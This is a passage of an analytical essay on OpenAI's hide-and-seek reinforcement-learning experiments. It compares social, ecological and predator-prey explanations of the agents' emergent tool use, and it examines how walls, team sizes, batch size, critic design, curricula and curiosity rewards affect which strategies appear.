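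Suppose there are twenty hypothetical species. Ten live among many predators, in groups of 30, and have large brains. The other ten live in safety, in groups of 5, and have small brains. Group size predicts brain size well across all twenty species. But if predators caused both differences, a safe species that began living in groups of 30 for some other reason would not evolve a larger brain. Van der Bijl and Kolm therefore want researchers either to include predation in their comparisons or to identify how a larger brain improves social behaviour and so leads to more offspring. Counting the seekers in hide-and-seek as a social pressure would treat the experiment as support for the social brain hypothesis, when its results may be due to being hunted.

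Biologists classify predation differently. Lein, Aprili and colleagues (2025), in *The meaning of social complexity*, list van der Bijl and Kolm's article among the "ecological explanations" of brain size. Wooster, Whiting and colleagues, in *Predator-prey interactions as drivers of cognitive evolution*, prefer a separate category. They quote an earlier description of predation as an "ecological theory yet to be fully evaluated", but object that the ecological hypothesis is mainly about plant food and variable surroundings. Their "predatory intelligence hypothesis" is that predators and prey make each other cleverer in an arms race. Their evidence includes findings that guppies exposed to heavy predation develop larger brains and that prey species that have evolved armour or spines tend to have smaller ones.

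In *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*, Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2026) instead extend the social category to include interactions with other species. They recorded how often wild magpies in Western Australia met other magpie groups and other species. Neither rate was related to the birds' performance on four cognitive tasks with food rewards. However, magpies that met other groups more often showed a larger difference between their responses to recordings of one unfamiliar bird and recordings of three, so the experience may matter for a narrower skill.

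### Arms races within and between species

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs classify arms races by two questions that the word "social" conflates. They ask whether the two sides belong to the same species, and whether the race is symmetric, with both sides under pressure to get better at the same thing.

| | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
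| **Within a species** | Males competing with other males | Queen and worker ants, over how parental investment is divided |
| **Between species** | Competing species, which tend to diverge rather than escalate | Cuckoos and the birds that raise their young |

Predators and prey are in the same category as cuckoos and their hosts, and Humphrey's clever rivals are in the same category as competing males. Hide-and-seek is asymmetric because hiding and finding are different tasks. If agents that share a policy count as members of one species, the standard game is most like the conflict between queen and worker ants. Dawkins and Krebs note that such conflicts raise special problems because the participants share a gene pool.

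In some runs, Baker and colleagues gave every agent its own parameters, so an improvement in one agent no longer changed the others. These runs were closer to a race between species, although the agents still had the same kind of body and the same learning algorithm. All six phases still appeared, so the sequence of strategies does not seem to depend on a shared policy. The shared policy is one of the main reasons for calling the opponents social.

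The stakes in real predation differ from those in the game. Dawkins and Krebs argue that the side under stronger selection may evolve faster, which they call the life-dinner principle. Their explanation, adapted from Aesop and quoted in Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle*, is that the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. In hide-and-seek the stakes are equal, because a hider loses one point and a seeker gains one for each step the hider is in view. A hider that has been seen also stays in the game and may get away. Dawkins and Krebs say that one way an arms race may end is for one side to die out. That can't happen in hide-and-seek because the program starts every game with both teams, so the seekers could fail for 270 million games and still go on to discover box surfing.

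### What theories of social intelligence require

A better test of the social interpretation is whether the game requires the abilities central to these theories, such as recognizing individuals, remembering past dealings, forming and changing alliances, and deceiving others.

The game gives agents almost no reason to recognize individuals. Baker and colleagues' list of observations includes the other agents' positions and teams but no individual labels, and the network processes all the other agents with the same formula. An agent could track one seeker through a game by its position, but in the standard version all seekers use the same policy, so telling them apart would help little.

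Memory of past dealings is useful when the same individuals meet again and differ in lasting ways. Lein and colleagues show why with a model in which animals contesting a resource can fight or give way. An animal remembers how strong its past opponents were and whether it beat them, and it won't fight if it remembers losing to one no stronger than its present opponent. In one of their examples, an animal has 180 contests in its life with six partners, about 30 with each. A larger memory helps it avoid fights it would lose, but uses more energy.

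Hide-and-seek agents use memory to track opponents that are out of sight, which prey animals need to do just as much. The agents have no reason to learn each other's reputations, because no seeker is reliably stronger, more honest or more forgiving than another.

The program fixes the teams for the whole game, so agents can't form any other alliances. The two teams also have nothing to trade, since any bargain that gave a hider an extra point would take one from each seeker. Ashton and colleagues mention primates that groom others in return for support in conflicts, and species in which the same individual is an insider in one setting and an outsider in another, but the game has no counterpart to either.

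Deception is possible in principle, because walls hide part of what each agent does. A hider might draw a seeker away from an unfinished shelter, but the whole team would lose points for every step in which the decoy was visible. Baker and colleagues do not report any deception among their six phases. Hiding a ramp inside a fort keeps it from the seekers, but this does not depend on deception, since it works just as well if they know where the ramp is.

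Humphrey thought that even chess left out an essential part of social life. A good chess player plays only to win, whereas social animals temper their selfishness with what he called sympathy, a tendency to make another's goals partly their own. Opponents in hide-and-seek have exactly opposite goals, so the contest between them lacks sympathy, as chess does.

The game meets one of the requirements for a social pressure, because the other side reacts and an agent's best move depends on what its opponent is likely to do next. But predators and prey face this demand too. Wooster and colleagues write that each has to judge the other's abilities and intentions and adjust during the encounter. The game largely lacks the demands that would distinguish a society from a hunt.

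Ashton and colleagues' version of the social explanation suits the game better, because it concerns contests with outsiders and requires no politics within the group. They propose that such contests favour a good memory for places and an ability to judge the other side's strength, which they call "Napoleonic" intelligence. Hide-and-seek teams vary in size and fight over access to a space, so both skills could be useful. But animals in these contests usually want the same thing, such as a territory, while a seeker has no use for a shelter once the hiders have left it.

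### Team-mates

Teammates are much easier to classify than opponents. They are the same kind of agent, they share a score, and they do better if they work together. This fits the cooperative side of the social explanation, which Ashton and colleagues trace to Robin Dunbar's argument that animals need well-coordinated groups to solve ecological problems.

Baker and colleagues report that hiders divide the work, often fetching one box each when they build a shelter. In a simpler version of the game with one fixed room, one hider pulled the ramp inside while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its partner. During surf defence, teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes in the preparation phase than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that larger teams can divide labour and do what a smaller team could not.

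The total number of boxes locked grows more slowly than the number of hiders. For every 100 boxes a lone hider locks, each member of a pair locks about 63 over the same number of games, and each member of a trio about 45. One likely reason is that the boxes run out. If a lone hider already locks more than half of them, a pair can't lock twice as many.

The totals are also weak evidence of coordination, because extra hiders would lock more boxes even if they ignored one another. Suppose that each hider locks a random share p of the boxes. Then n such hiders together lock a share of

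1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each hider independently locks 75 per cent of the boxes (an invented figure), two hiders lock about 94 per cent and three about 98 per cent. These are increases of 25 and 31 per cent over one hider, close to the reported 25 and 36. The box that one hider passed to another is more convincing evidence of teamwork, but Baker and colleagues chose that game as an illustration, so it does not show how often hiders cooperated in this way.

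Cooperation is also easier in hide-and-seek than in an animal group. Leibo and colleagues distinguish between challenges that come from outside a group and those that arise inside it, through poor coordination or competition between members. Hiders can get in each other's way, but they have no reason to compete. They all receive the same reward for staying hidden and lose no points for carrying boxes, so an agent gains nothing by leaving the work to others. Humphrey's primates depend on their group but also quarrel over food and mates, which might break it up.

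Hiders and primates are also in groups for different reasons. According to Lein and colleagues, the original social brain hypothesis held that primates formed groups to reduce predation, and that keeping those groups together then required larger brains. Hiders do not choose to be in a group, and although a larger team has more agents to move boxes, it is harder to hide, because the whole team loses the point if a seeker sees any one of them. All six phases of strategy also appeared with one hider against one seeker, so the sequence did not depend on teamwork.

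### World, opponents and team-mates

"Social" could refer to the opponents, the team-mates or both, so it is clearer to consider the world, the opponents and the team-mates separately. Whether the game supports the social or the ecological explanation then depends on how we classify the opponents. This is easiest to see with one agent on each side, where there are no team-mates.

| If opponents count as | Pressures in a one-against-one game | What the six phases would support |
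|---|---|---|
| A social pressure | Ecological and social | A mixed account, in which rivals give agents a reason to master the physical world |
| An ecological pressure | Ecological only | The ecological explanation, since tool use appeared without any social life |
| A separate, predatory pressure | Ecological and predatory | An arms race between hunters and hunted, as Wooster and colleagues propose |

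Every row describes the same behaviour, so measuring the six phases further could not show which row is right. The social label has the weakest case of the three because it rests mostly on how the agents are built, while most of the problems a seeker poses are ones a predator would also pose.

Whether the opponents adapt is separate from whether they are social. Predators can learn and evolve, and a rival of one's own species may not change its behaviour. An experimenter can stop the opponents from learning, remove the team-mates or take away the ramps, and compare the strategies that appear, without first deciding whether each is a social or an ecological pressure.

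## What changes when the world, the teams or the learner are altered?

Baker and colleagues trained agents in many settings besides the standard one. In the settings described here, hiders still face seekers that keep learning, but the walls, the boxes, the locks, the team sizes, the aim of the game or the learning method is different. Such a change can stop the sequence of phases early or make each phase take more games. These two effects are hard to tell apart because researchers have to end every run at some point.

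### Walls and team sizes

Step by step, Baker and colleagues reduced the variety of walls, teams and boxes in the standard game and counted how many phases still appeared.

| Walls | Agents on each team | Phases |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 to 3 | 6 |
| Random | 1, even with fixed box shapes | 6 |
| None | 1 to 3 | 4 |
| None | 1 | 2 |

The first row is the standard game. In the second, one hider plays against one seeker, and the boxes have the same shapes in every game. All six phases still appeared, so where there are walls, the sequence does not require teamwork, varied teams or varied box shapes.

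Without walls, teams of one to three agents went through four phases. If these came in the usual order, the last was ramp defence, and the seekers never began to surf. The physics allows surfing on an open floor, and a seeker on a box would meet fewer obstacles there. The seekers may not have surfed because there were too few boxes. Hiders in a room with one doorway can shut themselves in with a box or two, but a fort in the open needs a barrier on every side. If that takes four boxes, a game with three or four leaves none for a seeker to ride.

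With no walls and one agent on each side, only two phases appeared. A lone hider that must fetch four boxes in the 96-step preparation phase has 24 steps per box, while three hiders sharing the job have 72 agent-steps per box. A lone hider with a single doorway to close has much less to do, which would explain why team size mattered only when there were no walls.

The second of these two phases may have been something simpler than fort building. Baker and colleagues report that when they reduced the variety, the hiders sometimes learned, for example, to run away with a box as a movable shield. On an open floor, a shield works in any direction and takes no time to build.

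Each comparison in the table also changes several things at once. Removing the walls takes away rooms and cover, but also the variation in layout from game to game. Replacing teams of one to three with single agents removes team-mates, extra opponents and variation in team size. It may also remove an easier way to learn some skills. In the mixed version, the same policy plays in teams of every size, so it could learn to close a fort when three hiders share the work and then use that skill when a hider is alone. Games with one hider against three seekers, and three hiders against one seeker, would help to separate the effect of team-mates from that of opponents.

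*Visual Hide and Seek* (2019), which used a different version of the game, varied the conditions more selectively. It trained agents from scratch several times, each time changing one condition of the basic model. One variant slowed the hider down and another sped it up, which altered how dangerous the opponent was while the number of agents and the layout stayed the same. Other variants rewarded the hider for staying out of view or changed the complexity of the surroundings.

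Baker and colleagues report three runs for their main result but do not say how many runs each row of their comparison is based on. This matters because training involves a lot of chance. Suppose half of all runs in some setting reach four phases and the other half stop at two. Two runs in that setting would then differ half the time. A researcher who had changed the walls between the two runs could easily attribute the difference to the walls, even if changing them had no effect.

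The length of the runs matters just as much. Suppose that removing the walls only slows everything down by the same factor, and that the researchers stop at 458 million games, when surf defence appeared in the standard game. If learning is twice as slow, ramp defence arrives at 220 million games instead of 110 million, but surfing would not arrive until 760 million instead of 380 million, so they count four phases. If learning is six times as slow, forts arrive at 150 million games, but ramp use would not arrive until 600 million, so they count two. On these assumptions, any slowdown between about 1.2 and 4.2 times gives a count of four, and any between about 4.6 and 18 times gives a count of two. The table is therefore good evidence that walls make the later phases easier to reach, but weaker evidence that agents need walls to reach them.

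### The quadrant world

Baker and colleagues also built a simpler layout, the quadrant world, in which walls turn one corner of the play area into a room. Agents there can lock boxes but not ramps, so the hiders cannot use their defence from the standard game, which was to lock the ramps at the edge of the area. A seeker could fetch any ramp left outside the room. The hiders instead pulled the ramp into the room with them and closed the entrance.

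In both worlds, the seekers had learned to climb in, so the hiders faced the same problem, but how they solved it depended on the rule about locks. This is a small, clear example of opponents creating the need for a new strategy whose form depends on the world.

A later quadrant world, in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, has two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Agents can lock the ramp here, and the hiders used both defences: they moved the ramp into the room, or they pushed it far from the wall and locked it. A game lasts 80 steps, and the hiders' average score changed with each phase:

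| Phase | Hiders' average score |
|---|---|
| Running and chasing | about −20 |
| Fort building | about +30 |
| Ramp use | about +25 |
| Ramp defence | about +40 |

The seeker gained surprisingly little from the ramp. The hiders score two points less on a step when the seeker sees one of them than on a step when they stay hidden, so a fall in their score from 30 to 25 means only two or three more steps in view per game. The seeker probably failed to get in during most games and succeeded in a few. That small loss was still enough to make the hiders secure the ramp. Their score then rose above its level in the fort-building phase, so they must also have become better at hiding in other ways, perhaps by closing the door sooner.

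The sequence ends at ramp defence in this world because the seeker has nothing left to use. The only box is locked in the doorway, and the only ramp is locked or indoors. The researchers treat this as the equilibrium of the game. The seeker still adapts, but no adaptation helps it. In the standard game, the hiders often left spare boxes unlocked, and the seekers eventually learned to use them. The number of phases a game can have therefore depends on its stock of objects as well as on whether both sides keep learning.

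In the later quadrant world, the room is in the same corner in every game, yet four phases still appeared. Agents therefore do not need a new layout each time to get as far as ramp defence. They do not need hidden information either, because they got that far while receiving the position of every agent and object, including those behind a wall. Neither result extends to surfing, because this world has no spare box for it.

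### Long boxes and individual locks

Baker and colleagues found that the agents needed far more games to learn after either of two smaller changes to the standard world. One change lowered the minimum number of elongated boxes, and the other gave each agent its own lock in place of a lock shared by the team.

A long box helps because a hider can close a wide gap with it in one move. Suppose a beginner puts a box into a useful position in one attempt out of 20 (an invented figure). If one long box fills the gap, about one attempt in 20 brings a reward. If the gap takes two short boxes, and the hider places them independently, the rate falls to one in 400, even though the finished barricade would be just as good.

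Individual locks probably cause trouble early in training, when agents lock things mostly at random. If a hider locks a box in the wrong place, its team-mate can't move the box until that hider unlocks it, whereas with team locks the team-mate could unlock it itself. The seekers can't open the hiders' locks under either rule, so the change affects cooperation within a team much more than the security of a finished fort.

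These results show how much the agents' progress depended on the designers' choices. The designers did not reward the hiders for building, but they did decide how long the boxes should be and who could undo a lock. With other choices, the forts would have come much later. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such details can drastically affect how much experience the agents need.

### Games with food

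Baker and colleagues also added food to the game in three variants. In the first, hiders had food to collect while avoiding seekers, and the food stayed in one place. In the second, the food moved within a region, and the region's size affected the hiders' behaviour. In the third, the hiders had to protect the food from the seekers.

Simple geometry suggests why the size of the region matters. A fence round a square region has to be four times as long as one side, so doubling the side doubles the number of boxes needed. With nine boxes at most, the hiders cannot enclose the whole region once it exceeds a certain size. They then have to leave cover to get some of their food, or give it up. The size of the region can therefore determine whether the same agents, with the same opponents, face a building problem or a foraging problem.

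The most unexpected result came from the third game, where the hiders trapped the seekers. They already had everything they needed to build a fence of boxes round the food, which would seem the more natural solution. Trapping can take less building, because a trap needs to be only slightly larger than the seeker inside it, whereas a fence has to surround all the food. A trapped seeker is also harmless wherever the food is. As in ramp defence, the hiders deal with the threat at its source and leave what they are protecting where it is.

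Food gives the hiders a reason to go to certain places that is unrelated to the seekers, so these games are closer to the life of a foraging animal than the standard game is. Baker and colleagues found that agents learned to use tools in the alternative games too, and they conclude that interaction between agents is a promising way to obtain such skills. The result shows that tool use is not limited to the scoring rule of hide-and-seek, but not that food alone would have led to it, because all three games included opponents.

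### Batch size

The learner can also be changed without changing the game, for example by varying the batch size, which is the amount of recorded play used for each update of the networks. The standard batch is 64,000 ten-step pieces. The agents reached ramp defence with batches of 32,000 pieces or more, but never with 16,000 or 8,000.

Useful events are rare at first, so a small batch may contain none. The third column below shows the probability of this, using an invented rate of one successful ramp use per 10,000 pieces.

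| Pieces in a batch | Time steps | Chance that a batch contains no success | Ramp defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 80,000 | 45% | not reached |
| 16,000 | 160,000 | 20% | not reached |
| 32,000 | 320,000 | 4% | reached |
| 64,000 | 640,000 | 0.2% | reached |

A learner with small batches sees no fewer successes over the same number of games and makes more adjustments, but each adjustment is less reliable. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so it is about 2.8 times as large with 8,000 pieces as with 64,000. A batch with no successes contains no evidence in favour of using the ramp, and adjusting the policy to it may undo part of what the learner gained from an earlier batch.

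According to OpenAI, larger batches above the threshold greatly reduced the hours of training, but from 32,000 pieces upwards they made little difference to the number of games. OpenAI reports only that the two smallest batches did not lead to ramp defence "in the allotted number of episodes", so agents trained with them might have learned it later.

Mei and colleagues, who reproduced the first four phases, also consider an extremely large batch necessary. Their example is 320,000 time steps, or 32,000 pieces, which is the smallest batch that worked for OpenAI. When they doubled the size of the play area, they tried batches four and eight times that size. The larger of these, combined with twice the hardware, halved the training time in one arrangement of their computers but did not clearly help in another, so a bigger batch does not reliably speed up training in a harder world.

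By contrast, Kamal and colleagues report that their agents developed strategies with a batch about one-twentieth the size of OpenAI's. But their game rewards useful actions more directly. Seekers receive a small reward for every frame in which they have a hider in sight, and an episode ends as soon as a seeker collides with a hider. Hiders get a reward for closing a door or window. When useful actions bring an immediate reward, even a small batch contains plenty of examples. The threshold that Baker and colleagues found would therefore probably shift if either their learner or their game changed.

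### What the critic sees, and who shares a policy

Baker and colleagues also trained agents with a critic that received only what the agent could see, instead of the full state of the game. These agents learned to build forts and use ramps, but the hiders never learned to keep the ramps from the seekers.

An example with invented numbers shows how a restricted view can hinder training. A hider locks a ramp at the edge of the area and goes into its fort, where it can no longer see the ramp. From then on, it can expect 100 more points if the ramp is locked and 40 if it is free. A critic with the full state can estimate these values separately, but one that has only the hider's view, and has lost track of the ramp, must give both situations the same estimate, perhaps 70. Training uses such estimates to credit earlier actions, so locking the ramp gets credit for little of its 60-point advantage.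 A good memory would help, but the critic would first have to learn to remember the ramp.

The hiders in this experiment met every condition that the usual explanations require. They were under pressure because the seekers were climbing into their forts. They could move and lock the ramps, and the preparation phase gave them time to do so. The policy received the same observations as in the standard version. Only the evaluation of its actions during training was poorer, and that was enough to end the sequence at ramp use.

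Giving every agent its own parameters did less harm, since it only slowed the six phases down. A shared policy learns from every agent's practice, which is two agents' worth in a one-against-one game and six in a three-against-three game. Separate networks each get only one agent's worth. They also have to learn the same basic skills from scratch, because a seeker can't benefit from what the hiders have learned about grabbing and dragging.

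### Where training starts

In the standard method, agents begin every training game at the beginning. To practise a late part of a manoeuvre, they first have to get through all the earlier parts. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* shows how costly this can be with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. Two players play up to n rounds. The first player gets a point only by winning all of them, and the game ends at the first round that this player fails to win. Random play wins a round one time in three, so it wins all n rounds with probability

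(1/3)ⁿ.

For ten rounds, that is once in 59,049 games. If the learner can store every situation it has reached and restart from any of them, it needs three attempts on average to get from one round to the next, or 3 × 9 = 27 to reach the tenth. It can then learn the last round first, use the result to learn the ninth, and so on back to the first. The researchers calculate that this takes fewer than 65 × 9 = 585 further steps. The effort grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas with the ordinary method it triples with every round added.

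Their training method for hide-and-seek applies the same idea. It stores up to 10,000 situations from earlier play and begins 70 per cent of the games from one of them. To choose a situation, it gives each one a weight that, in its simplest form, is

w = α × (recent change in the estimated score)² + (variance between the two sides' estimates),

with α set to 1 for hide-and-seek. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the critics of the two sides ought to agree once the signs are reversed. Suppose that the hiders' critic expects 20 points for the hiders in some situation and the seeker's critic expects 10 for them, and that both figures have risen by 5 since the last round of training. The change contributes 5² = 25. The two estimates each lie 5 away from their average, so the variance is also 25, and the weight is 50. A situation that both critics have valued at 20 for some time has a weight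 of 0, and there is little left to learn from it.

Agents using this method went through all four phases of the small quadrant world with half as many samples as ordinary self-play needed. The physics, objects, scoring and underlying learning algorithm were the same in both cases. It makes more sense to count the method as part of the learner than as a change to the world, even though it changes the starting positions. The agents still have to master the ordinary game, and the method uses the learner's own estimates to choose where practice begins.

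### The learner as a third cause

The ecological and social explanations differ on what makes clever behaviour worthwhile. In hide-and-seek, the world determines which strategies are possible, and the opponents determine which of those are useful. Whether the agents find a useful strategy depends on the learner. The hiders with the restricted critic could have locked the ramps and would have benefited from doing so, but they did not learn to.

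The arrangement of the computers also affected how many games the agents needed. With OpenAI's settings, Mei and colleagues' fastest version reached ramp defence in fewer games and less time. They attribute part of this to better engineering, which reduced how much network delays and out-of-date recordings interfered with learning. The number of games before a phase appears therefore does not directly measure how hard the world is or how strong the competition has been.

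This makes negative results difficult to interpret. If OpenAI had used only batches of 16,000 pieces, its researchers would have seen no ramp defence and might have wrongly concluded that competition can't take agents beyond using ramps. Nothing in the game or the opponents' behaviour would have shown them that the batch was too small.

The same doubt applies to the comparison of walls and team sizes. A learning method that suits a world with rooms may work poorly on an open floor, where hiders have to place more boxes before they gain anything and presumably succeed less often. So the lone hiders on the open floor might have needed a larger batch or a longer run more than they needed walls. Training them again with batches of 128,000 pieces would be a simple way to test this.

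## Can the tool use be learned without an adapting opponent?

In every variant so far, both teams kept learning. An opponent that keeps learning gives a team a reason to use objects, tasks that get harder as the team improves, and varied situations to practise in. Each of these could in principle come from another source.

Hiders gain from closing a doorway only if they have an opponent, but that opponent does not have to learn. A seeker that followed the same route past the doorway in every game would give them enough reason to close it. The sequence of tasks does depend on learning, because in self-play opponents get harder to beat only as both sides improve. Opponents also add variety by approaching from different sides and making different mistakes, although the randomized layouts already supply much of it.

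Researchers have tried several replacements for the opponent, including curiosity, a hider that never moves, and puzzles with a stated goal.

### Curiosity in place of competition

Intrinsic motivation replaces the task reward with a reward for reaching novel or unpredictable states. Baker and colleagues put agents in the hide-and-seek world without the hide-and-seek score and rewarded them for novelty in two ways.

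The simpler method, count-based exploration, keeps a tally of the situations an agent has been in. The program sorts each number that describes the situation into one of 30 bins, combines the results into a code, and counts how often that code has come up. If the count is N, the agent receives

0.1 / √N.

The first visit to a situation is worth 0.1 points, the hundredth 0.01 and the ten-thousandth 0.001, so the agent scores highest by looking for situations it has rarely visited.

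The other method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random parameters and turns each situation into a list of 64 arbitrary numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers in the situations the agent visits. The agent's reward is the squared error of the prediction, which is small for familiar situations and usually large for unfamiliar ones. The reward can fall even if the agent never meets exactly the same situation twice, because the second network also gets better at predicting the numbers for similar situations.

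Baker and colleagues tried three versions of the count and one of the network method, with three runs of each:

| Method | Agents | What determines novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | Positions of the boxes on the floor |
| Count | 1 | Positions, rotation and velocity of the boxes |
| Count | 1 to 3 | Everything the agents observe |
| Random network distillation | 1 to 3 | Everything the agents observe |

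The agent regularly handled boxes and learned to find its way around when the count included only box positions. When the count included more, the agents moved less and the boxes moved much less. Random network distillation did slightly better than counting when both used the full observations.

A rough calculation suggests why the boxes stopped moving. Suppose an agent leaves the boxes alone for 240 steps. If the count covers only box positions, the state never changes, and the shrinking bonuses add up to at most about 3 points. An agent that created a new arrangement of boxes at every step would get 24. But if the count covers everything the agent observes, including its 30 distance sensors, turning on the spot changes most of the readings, so nearly every step looks new and the agent can collect close to 24 points without touching a box. If the count includes the boxes' rotation and velocity,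 spinning a box in place may earn as much as moving it across the room.

Other agents add to the problem because their movements also change what an agent observes. Baker and colleagues mention the related "noisy TV" problem, in which a curious agent has no reason to leave a screen that shows random pictures, since every picture is new.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" concludes that count-based exploration in a complex world needs a person to pick out the features that matter, and that self-play does not need this much supervision. The first claim follows from the paper's results, but the second is less clear, because the score in hide-and-seek also singles out one feature, the line of sight between agents, which boxes happen to be good at blocking.

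The experiment also does not show what happens when only the opponent is missing, because the curious agents had a different reward and different starting positions. Baker and colleagues confined the starting positions of agents and objects to a quarter of the play area so that there would be something left to explore, whereas the standard game scatters them at random. Two of the versions had a single agent and so removed team-mates as well as opponents. The other two kept up to three learning agents but gave them nothing to compete for. Baker and colleagues also trained some of the curious agents for later tests on new tasks, and they left ramps out of the training when the test had none, so those agents could not have learned to use a ramp.

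Movement is also a poor measure of tool use. An agent that pushes boxes around to produce new arrangements is manipulating objects, but tool use, by definition, requires using them to change something else. A fort that closes a doorway has no special value for such an agent, because the bonus depends on how often the agent has met an arrangement. If the program divides the floor into 30 × 30 = 900 cells, three boxes have up to 900³, or about 729 million, arrangements. Even if the agent built a fort by chance, the fort would soon become familiar and its bonus would shrink.

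Curiosity can therefore replace some of what an opponent provides. It leads the agent to varied situations, and as these become familiar, the agent has to go further to find new ones. But it gives the agent no lasting reason to put a box in one place rather than another. A cleaner test of the opponent's role would keep the same scoring, walls, objects and starting positions, and replace only the learning opponent with one that doesn't learn.

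### A hider that never moves

*Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests this for ramp use only. A hider sits in a closed corner room and cannot move. A seeker starts outside with one ramp, and at each step it receives +1 if it can see the hider and −1 if it can't. The seeker knows where everything is, even behind walls. A run succeeds if the seeker has found the hider in the last five steps.

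Chen and colleagues are right to call this a single-agent scenario, because an object such as a lamp could replace the hider. The hider gives the seeker a reason to climb the wall but doesn't adjust the difficulty. The training algorithm makes the task easier at first and harder later by choosing where each game starts.

The aim is a high success rate from all possible starting positions, but a beginner learns little from most of them. Let V be the seeker's success rate from a given start, p the even distribution over all starts, and q the distribution of the starts used in training. Chen and colleagues show that

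average of V under p ≥ (average of V under q) + (average of V × log(p/q) under q).

Practice raises the first term on the right, and a better choice of starts raises the second. Suppose only the ramp's position varies, the ramp can stand in any of 900 cells, and the seeker practises with 9 of them and always succeeds. The second term is then log(9/900), or about −4.6. If the seeker can master 90 cells, the term rises to −2.3, and with all 900 it reaches zero. So once the seeker has mastered its current starts, the way to raise the total is to add new ones.

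The algorithm does this approximately. It keeps one list of starts the seeker has mastered and another of starts from which the seeker sometimes succeeds. It takes 95 per cent of practice games from the second list. Whenever the seeker masters a start, the algorithm creates new ones by shifting the positions about one cell away from those already mastered, with some random variation. It discards any that are physically impossible, such as those with a ramp inside a wall. The experimenters supply the first starts, with the ramp against the wall and the seeker next to the ramp.

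The task therefore requires tool use only as the starting positions spread out and the ramp begins farther from the wall, so that the seeker has to drag it there.

Chen and colleagues compared their algorithm with four other ways of choosing the starts. Each method had 25 million time steps, and the table gives the average and spread over three runs.

| Method | How it chooses tasks | Success rate |
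|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Every start is equally likely | 15.3% ± 16.1 |
| GoalGAN | A neural network generates tasks of medium difficulty | 6.4% ± 7.5 |
| AMIGo | A second learner sets increasingly hard goals | 40.8% ± 29.2 |
| Reverse curriculum | Starts move gradually away from the goal | 76.7% ± 2.1 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | Starts spread out from easy ones | 99.7% ± 0.5 |

The hider gave the seeker the same reason to use the ramp in every row, so the differences come from how the practice tasks were chosen. With uniform sampling, the tasks varied widely but were not ordered from easy to hard, and the seeker usually failed. The large spread suggests that some runs got much further than others, and longer training might have helped them all. In this small world, a suitable sequence of starting positions can evidently replace an improving opponent.

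The method also used very little experience. It trained for 25 million steps on a single desktop computer, or about 417,000 games of 60 steps each. OpenAI's seekers began to use ramps after about 100 million games of 240 steps, or 24 billion steps, nearly a thousand times as many. But OpenAI's agents also had to learn to chase, hide and build forts in that time, in changing layouts and without seeing through walls, so the difference doesn't measure how much training an adapting opponent adds.

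*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* repeats the task with a different way of choosing starting states. One seeker learns, and the hider follows a fixed policy. The paper reports a reward curve but no success rates, and says its method needs a comparable number of samples to Chen and colleagues' method. Its method also moved through the four phases of the quadrant world faster, but both sides learned in that experiment, so the result is not evidence about learning without an adapting opponent.

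Chen and colleagues also removed the opponent in a game where agents have to lock every box and return to where they started. The agents receive a reward when all the boxes are locked and a larger one when everybody is back. Two agents with two boxes succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time after 180 million steps, while the other methods tested managed 5 per cent at most. After 230 million steps in total, four agents with four boxes reached 97.0 per cent. Here too the order of the lessons mattered, and adding agents before boxes worked much better than the reverse. With a direct reward and a suitable sequence of tasks, the agents thus learned to lock boxes. This is one of the hiders' main skills, though it is not in itself tool use.

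### What the experimenters already knew

The ramp task relies heavily on what agents discovered in the self-play experiment. In that experiment, hiders had to find out that a closed shelter protects them, and seekers had to find out that a ramp lets them get over its walls. Chen and colleagues began with the shelter closed, put a single ramp outside it and chose first lessons in which the ramp was already in place. They fairly describe the result as reproducing ramp use. Yi Wu, a researcher on the original project, co-wrote both papers that used a fixed hider.

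These hints may explain part of the method's lead. Chen and colleagues also gave GoalGAN and AMIGo easy first tasks, but only in two simpler games without ramps, where their own method still did better. For the ramp task, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the algorithm and how much from knowing where to put the ramp.

The method in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses the agents' earlier play in the two-sided game, but it uses Chen and colleagues' easy starts for the ramp task with a fixed hider. In the ramp task, the experimenters' knowledge therefore partly replaces the agents' own history, which is used in self-play.

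Designing lessons in ramp use takes little special knowledge. Anyone who wants an agent to get over a wall might think of putting a ramp against it, even without having seen hide-and-seek. Box surfing is much harder to plan for. It surprised OpenAI's researchers, so they could hardly have designed lessons for it in advance. Now that it is known, an experimenter could start the seeker on top of a loose box beside the fort, then farther away, then on the floor next to a locked ramp. If the seeker learned to surf this way in a few million steps, that would show that surfing is easy to learn with the right lessons, but not how an agent could discover it when nobody knows that surfing exists.

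A fixed hider also makes lessons simpler to arrange. Chen and colleagues point out that their method assumes the set of mastered tasks grows steadily, which holds only when all the agents cooperate. Against a learning opponent, a mastered task can become unsolved again, as sealing a room does once seekers learn to bring a ramp, so the algorithm would have to keep rechecking its list of mastered tasks.

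### Puzzles with a stated goal

Experimenters don't need an opponent to give an agent a reason to use tools if they are willing to reward the result they want. Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019), in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, did this with the Virtual Tools game, a set of puzzles in which the player has to get a red object into a green area by placing one of three tools in a two-dimensional scene. The simulation then runs, and the player can only watch as the tool falls, blocks something or sets off a catapult. If the attempt fails, the scene resets.

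Allen and colleagues asked 94 people to try 14 levels each from a set of 20. They solved 81 per cent on average and needed about 4.5 attempts per level, compared with about 4.2 for a computer model. The model picks a movable object, proposes placing a tool above or below it, and runs four slightly noisy simulations of what would happen. It tries the placement if the predicted result is good enough. If five placements in a row fall short, it tries the best of them anyway. It uses both the simulated and the real results to choose its next placements.

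The model also learns from near misses. It scores an action as

1 − (closest distance to the goal with the tool / closest distance without it).

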